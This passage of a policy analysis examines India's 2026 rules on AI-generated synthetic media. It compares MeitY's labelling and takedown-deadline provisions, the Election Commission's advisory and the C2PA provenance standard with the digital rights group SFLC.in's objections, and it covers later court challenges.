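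Platforms had also done poorly at labelling AI content voluntarily. The day after MeitY published its draft, Indicator reported that five platforms had correctly labelled only 169 of its 516 test posts containing AI images and videos. In its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues found better results in September 2026, when platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads and Instagram labelled 14 of 17. Their sample was small and came from different tools, so comparing the Instagram figures does not reliably measure improvement.

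The same researchers examined 500 public posts, most of which they found through keywords such as "flood" and "war". Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified.

Most of the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded already carried a marker that the platform only had to read, so many of these failures were not caused by the difficulty of detecting deepfakes. This favours the narrower duty that WITNESS proposed, under which platforms would "preserve and display provenance signals, not … generate or verify them". It would require far less guessing about genuine videos. It would miss forgeries made with tools that leave no marker, but the detectors that rule 4(1A) relied on would miss some of those too.

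Later events give some support to both sides. In 2026, with labelling rules in force, officials asked Meta why unlabelled AI videos were still visible on its platforms, according to NDTV's *Meta Tells Centre How It Plans To Curb Deepfakes, Bots*. The government had summoned the company because Facebook had temporarily restricted a selfie video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, which Meta blamed on its automated filters. The report doesn't connect that mistake to the labelling rules, but it does show that a platform can leave up synthetic videos it should label while restricting a lawful post.

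### The Election Commission's advisory and SFLC.in's earlier request

SFLC.in preferred the Election Commission's advisory of 24 October 2025 to the draft for its rules on consent, removal and record-keeping. It acknowledged that the advisory had "similar labelling and disclosure mandates", but did not mention that the advisory set the same label size as the draft. The advisory required labels on campaign material to cover at least 10% of the visible area (Joy, 2025) or the first 10% of audio.

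The Commission was stricter than MeitY in one respect, since it wanted the label on a video at the top of the screen, according to Lokmat Times. Its labelling duty covered any AI-altered image, audio or video used in a campaign, whether or not it was deceptive. The suggested labels included "Digitally Enhanced", so a candidate's AI-retouched portrait would apparently need a label. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* reported that the Commission later repeated the 10% figure for assembly elections in Tamil Nadu.

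SFLC.in cannot consistently criticise MeitY for the 10% label and overlook the same label in the advisory. The advisory's other provisions better support SFLC.in's preference for it. The consent clause applied only to content "reasonably likely to mislead or deceive the electorate". The three-hour deadline applied to material on official party accounts, according to ThePrint. A party knows whether it used AI to make its own video, so it can answer a complaint quickly without a detector. But the deadline would not cover the same deepfake if a supporter posted it from a private account.

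Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI generated content in political campaigns* (2025) noted that the Commission also relied on its constitutional power over elections. It could make a party label its own videos without threatening a platform's safe harbour.

In March 2024, SFLC.in had asked platforms to make manipulated media distinguishable and label it. Its 2025 comments do not withdraw that request. SFLC.in can consistently want labels and still object to a legal duty to make them permanent, especially when a company could lose safe harbour over a missing one. People could remove labels just as easily in 2024, but the letters presented labelling as one measure among several, and an imperfect label can still be useful in that role.

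SFLC.in's 2024 and 2025 positions are harder to reconcile on how platforms should check for manipulated videos. To label such a video, a platform must first identify it through the uploader's declaration, a marker in the file or its own examination. In 2024 SFLC.in left the method to the platforms. In 2025 it objected to the pressure to monitor but did not explain how else a platform would find manipulated videos when uploaders lie about them.

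## The 2026 rules and the further draft: what SFLC.in welcomed and opposed

MeitY notified the final version of its amendment, the 2026 SGI Rules, on 10 February 2026. The rules came into force ten days later, leaving intermediaries very little time to prepare, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026). On 26 February, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) added the penal code to a passage that had cited only the code of criminal procedure.

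In the 2026 rules, SFLC.in got much of what it wanted on the definition of SGI but little on platforms' duties. The rules also shortened takedown deadlines, a change that was not in the October draft.

### What MeitY changed

In Singh's summary, SGI now means audio, visual or audio-visual material made or changed with AI or algorithms so that it looks real. The definition leaves out routine good-faith edits, accessibility enhancements and certain educational or conceptual uses. The draft probably covered the student's machine-written summary and the brightened wedding photograph, both harmless. The new definition excludes them because the summary is text and the brightening is a routine edit. The cloned voice that asks a mother for money is still SGI. A chatbot's hoax needs no label, but it is still "information" under the older rules, so a platform may have to remove it.

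The exemption for good-faith edits requires somebody to judge good faith. Brightening a photograph is routine, but it can also hide the bruises on a man who has been in police custody. MeitY's FAQ exempts technical changes and changes for clarity if they do not misrepresent anything, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*. That test is sensible, but a platform that sees only the finished picture may be unable to apply it.

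MeitY also separated unlawful SGI from the rest. *AI-generated content and combating deepfakes* (Nishith Desai Associates, 2026) explains that an intermediary offering an AI tool must prevent people from generating prohibited SGI with it and must prominently label the SGI it permits. This partly answers SFLC.in's complaint that the draft contained nothing aimed at specific harms. A real woman is better off if a tool refuses to undress her photograph than if it does so and adds a label. The duty applies only to intermediaries, however, and it remains uncertain whether chatbots qualify.

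A more flexible "prominent" standard replaced the requirement that labels cover at least 10% of the picture, as Singh reports. The legal education site LawSikho states that the 10% minimum still applies. However, SFLC.in reported that MeitY proposed in a later draft to replace the words "prominent visibility" in the labelling rule, and those words could not have been there if the 10% minimum had survived.

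### The new deadlines

MeitY's answers to common questions, reproduced on the website *IT Act & Rules*, list four changes:

| What starts the clock | Rule | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice to remove content | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual material or impersonation, including morphed images | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
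| A user's request to remove other prohibited content | 3(2)(a)(i), proviso | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user grievance | 3(2)(a)(i) | 15 days | 7 days |

The limits apply to all content, synthetic or not. The public had no chance to comment on them in October. In March 2026, the technology policy site MediaNama (2026) filed a freedom of information request asking whether MeitY had consulted anyone about the three-hour rule.

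Some newspapers later mistook these deadlines for proposals. The New Indian Express published *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) on 6 August, and the next day Singh gave the current limit as 36 hours. But according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes* (2026), the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, had just told the lower house of parliament that the three-hour and two-hour limits already applied. Prasada was right, because the limits took effect with the rest of the rules on 20 February.

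### SFLC.in's statement of February 2026

In *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*, SFLC.in agreed that the harms of SGI "need to be dealt with". It welcomed four changes: exemptions for text and good-faith use; a distinction between lawful and unlawful SGI, with penalties only for the unlawful kind; "technical feasibility" as the limit on what platforms must do to mark and detect SGI; and a duty to send users notices every quarter.

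SFLC.in was too generous about the penalties. Platforms must label lawful SGI too, and those that fail to comply can lose safe harbour, as ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported, citing the government's answer to parliament. The distinction between lawful and unlawful SGI therefore protects a person who posts a harmless synthetic video more than a platform that fails to label it.

SFLC.in also had five concerns:

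- Platforms may give a complainant information about the user who broke the rules, and the rules set no procedure for this.
- The rules imply that AI generation tools are intermediaries.
- The shorter deadlines apply "regardless of the nature of the violation", which SFLC.in expected to eliminate human review and lead to over-censorship.
- Labels and watermarks must still be permanent, although MeitY has prescribed no standards.
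- The "deemed failure" clause survives, so a platform can lose safe harbour "upon mere awareness" of a breach.

SFLC.in's concern about disclosing users' identities was new, and it was right to want a procedure. There is a real case for disclosure, because a woman cannot easily sue an anonymous account that has posted a sexual deepfake of her. Freshfields describes it as disclosure to victims, which narrows it, but at first a platform has only the complainant's word that he is a victim. If a factory owner complains that an anonymous worker's satirical video impersonates him, and the platform hands over the worker's name, the worker may lose his job before anyone has decided whether the video was unlawful. A court could hear both sides before the name is disclosed.

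SFLC.in also asked whether platforms might link identity documents to accounts and so create a register of users. This concern is more speculative, because a platform can disclose only what it holds, and SFLC.in's statement identifies no duty to collect more.

SFLC.in's complaint about permanence is hard to reconcile with its praise for the feasibility limit. If a company must embed lasting metadata only as far as technology allows, it does not break the rule merely because perfect permanence is impossible. SFLC.in can still fairly object that nobody has defined what is feasible. A small company may think a watermark is beyond its means and find out only in court that a judge disagrees.

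The government had not tried to strip any platform of safe harbour when a parliamentary committee reported in March 2026. The Home Ministry told the committee that it had taken no action against any intermediary and that officials called meetings with platforms that were late, according to ThePrint's *No platform's ever lost safe harbour* (2026). The committee wanted audits and penalties. SFLC.in's fear of over-removal does not depend on actual penalties, since a company's lawyers have to plan for what the rules allow, but the record so far gives platforms some reason to doubt the threat.

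### Fast removal and the victims of deepfakes

The same committee made the best argument for short deadlines. ThePrint reported that in July 2025 its members pressed for a limit shorter than 36 hours because a morphed or intimate image can go viral within hours and do irreparable harm. Officials likewise told Singh that a 36-hour limit was inadequate once content had spread. This argument is persuasive for intimate images, because people copy them quickly and the public loses almost nothing if a platform mistakenly takes one down for a day.

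But most of that argument supports the two-hour limit, which a victim can trigger with her own complaint. The three-hour limit begins with a court order or government notice, and the notice may concern any kind of unlawful content. Police can send a notice on a victim's behalf, so she may benefit from that limit too. MeitY could have given her this benefit by shortening the deadline only for notices about intimate images.

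SFLC.in's objection concerned "general violations and grievance redressal", so it can support fast removal of sexual deepfakes without contradicting itself. In 2024 it had pressed platforms to obey the 24-hour rule for removing them. In February, however, it did not explicitly distinguish between the two kinds of cases, and it missed a weakness in the two-hour rule. That rule also covers impersonation, so when a politician complains about a satirical deepfake, the platform has two hours to decide whether the clip is satire.

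SFLC.in earlier preferred the Election Commission's advisory, which had a three-hour limit. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a party that deletes its own video too hastily silences only itself, while a platform silences someone else. But it does mean that SFLC.in can't object to a three-hour limit as such. Whether the limit is reasonable depends on how much the person who has to act already knows and whom a mistake would harm.

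*Shreya Singhal* relieved platforms of judging every complaint for themselves, but a person still has to check the notices that come from the government. In July 2026, Delhi Police sent platforms notices about content they called "objectionable, abusive, and offensive". SFLC.in pointed out that none of these words appears among the grounds in Article 19(2). A competent lawyer would spot this quickly, but a platform can hardly get an answer from the police within three hours, let alone a ruling from a judge. SFLC.in's objection is strongest in cases like this, which have little to do with deepfakes.

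Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India from January to June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025, Surya and Usmani reported in *Blocked, never told why*. The new deadlines were in force for about four of those six months. But they determine how fast a platform must act, not how many notices officials send, and the total covers all kinds of content. The deadlines may still have contributed to the rise by encouraging automation, since a company with three hours to answer each notice has a reason to let software do it. SFLC.in noted that Meta had introduced features to block flagged content automatically and at scale.

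The government and SFLC.in also give different accounts of what kind of content was taken down. According to Surya and Usmani, the government's Press Information Bureau attributes most takedowns of the past two years to financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in found that most of the content removed after a large youth protest in May 2026 was political. Both could be true, because SFLC.in studied a short and unusually political period. An unnamed official told the German broadcaster DW that there was "no intent to target legitimate criticism". In OPB's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026), Prateek Waghre, a researcher at the Tech Global Institute, described the withheld posts he had seen as "really stuff that's critical of the government".

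SFLC.in connected the deadlines with censorship most directly in its *Statement on Opaque and Arbitrary Takedowns of Online Speech* of March 2026. One of its examples was the blocking of the Instagram account of The Wire, a news site, for more than two hours over a cartoon critical of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The Wire reported this on 9 February, the day before MeitY notified the new rules, so the three-hour limit cannot have caused it. SFLC.in argued more narrowly that the shorter deadlines would increase the scale of an existing practice. Meta's figures are consistent with this but don't prove it.

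### Continuous labels and the C2PA standard

On 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the SGI Rules came into force, MeitY released further draft amendments. SFLC.in urged MeitY to withdraw them "in their entirety", mostly because of clauses on data retention, ordinary users who post about news, and advisories. One clause dealt directly with deepfakes and would require visual labels to have a "continuous and clearly visible display" throughout the content, instead of "prominent visibility". SFLC.in dates this clause to the March draft, though MeitY may have added it when it later extended the draft.

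The change would close a gap in the existing wording, under which a tool could arguably comply by showing a large notice for only the first three seconds of a minute-long video. Someone could then clip the next ten seconds and repost them as an unlabelled deepfake. A continuous label would remain in the clip, although cropping the frame could still remove it. But honest creators would also have to keep a notice on screen throughout an AI-animated film if it looked real enough to count as SGI.

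SFLC.in replied, as it had in 2025, that permanent labels may not be technically feasible. This is true, but the objection mostly applies to a different rule, because it concerns whether someone can remove a label later. Keeping a notice on screen throughout a video is easy. SFLC.in asked MeitY to specify standards for watermarks and labels "in line with globally recognized standards like C2PA".

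C2PA's standard attaches a signed history to a file. In outline:

1. A camera, editing program or AI tool records facts about how it made the file, such as the name of the tool.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short string of characters that will no longer match if someone alters the content.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key, and a certificate connects that key to a company or device.
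4. A platform that receives the file recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, the platform knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the content since.

An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so that a photograph carries a history of its changes. The signature does not show that the picture is true, because the camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen displaying a deepfake.

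A named standard would give companies a clear test of compliance and let platforms read markers written by other companies' tools. But it would not meet SFLC.in's own objection, since a screenshot loses C2PA metadata, and the standard does not settle how large a visible label must be or how long it must stay on screen. SFLC.in's request therefore makes most sense for the metadata duty already in the SGI Rules. It is reasonable there, especially if the rules accept C2PA as one way to comply and allow others.

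### Whether an advisory can bind platforms

The same draft would add rule 3(4), requiring intermediaries to comply with MeitY's advisories, guidelines, clarifications and similar instructions on their duties under the IT Rules. MeitY would have to issue these in writing, state their legal basis and whom they cover, and keep them consistent with the Act and the rules. Compliance would become part of due diligence, so a platform that ignored an advisory on deepfakes could lose safe harbour. In 2023 MeitY had written as though this were already the law.

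SFLC.in mainly argues that the state cannot restrict speech through an advisory, because Article 19(2) requires a "law" and an advisory is not one. It relies on *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986), in which a school had expelled three Jehovah's Witness children for declining to sing the national anthem. The Supreme Court held that the education department's instructions had no statutory force and could not justify the restriction.

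MeitY could fairly answer that no statute stood behind the Kerala instructions, whereas a platform that obeyed an advisory under rule 3(4) would be obeying a rule made under the IT Act. SFLC.in's point about Parliament is harder to answer, because section 87(3) requires the government to lay its rules before Parliament, and rule 3(4) would let MeitY lay one rule and then create further duties by letter. The wording of section 79 also supports SFLC.in, although SFLC.in did not use it. Safe harbour depends partly on guidelines that the government "may prescribe", and the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules.

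The requirement that advisories be consistent with the Act offers some protection. But a company that thought an advisory went too far would have to challenge it in court, or disobey it and risk losing its safe harbour. SFLC.in cited MeitY's advisories on AI models as an example of what could become binding. The version of 1 March 2024, which required government permission for "unreliable" models, lasted two weeks. If rule 3(4) had been in force, a cautious company might have withdrawn a product from India in that time.

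SFLC.in also objected that the draft required no consultation or public notice. It noted that the telecommunications department had recently sent controversial directions straight to companies, and the public learned of them from reporters. The objection is sound, and MeitY could address much of it by adding a duty to publish.

Its remaining argument, that rule 3(4) would lower the standard of "actual knowledge" in *Shreya Singhal*, is weaker. That standard concerns when a platform must remove particular material, while due diligence is a separate condition. An advisory about the design of labels does not give a platform knowledge of an unlawful post. The argument would apply if MeitY used an advisory to demand the removal of specific content, which the draft did not clearly rule out.

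### The position in December 2026

The SGI Rules are in force, but rule 3(4) still appears to be a proposal. On 22 August 2026, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) quoted an official as saying that MeitY might notify that rule separately from the rest of the draft. MeitY does not appear to have done so since.

MeitY has meanwhile issued an advisory that addresses a request from SFLC.in. In July and again in August, SFLC.in asked that every affected user receive the notice under which a platform removed their post. In October, a High Court held that natural justice requires telling affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). MeitY then called on platforms to share government takedown notices with those users and to explain the action taken and the alleged violation, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users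 about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December. The advisory does not cover orders under section 69A, a separate blocking power for grounds such as national security and public order.

SFLC.in's view of advisories implies that platforms are free to ignore this one, whereas rule 3(4) would make it compulsory. That is an argument for the rule, but not a strong one, because MeitY can put a duty to notify users into the IT Rules themselves. MeitY could not then withdraw that protection by sending another letter.

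The court challenges concern takedown notices more than labels. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani petitioned the Bombay High Court on 4 February 2026, six days before MeitY notified the SGI Rules, according to Particle.news' *Kunal Kamra, Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay High Court to Halt Sahyog Portal*. They want to stop officials from using Sahyog, the Home Ministry's portal for sending removal notices to platforms, and from acting under rule 3(1)(d). They argue that the system bypasses the notice, hearing and reasoned orders that section 69A requires. SFLC.in noted that X lost a similar case in the Karnataka High Court and that its appeal was pending in March. If the challengers win, officials may lose the power to trigger the three-hour takedown deadline with a notice, but court orders would still trigger it and the labelling duties would remain.
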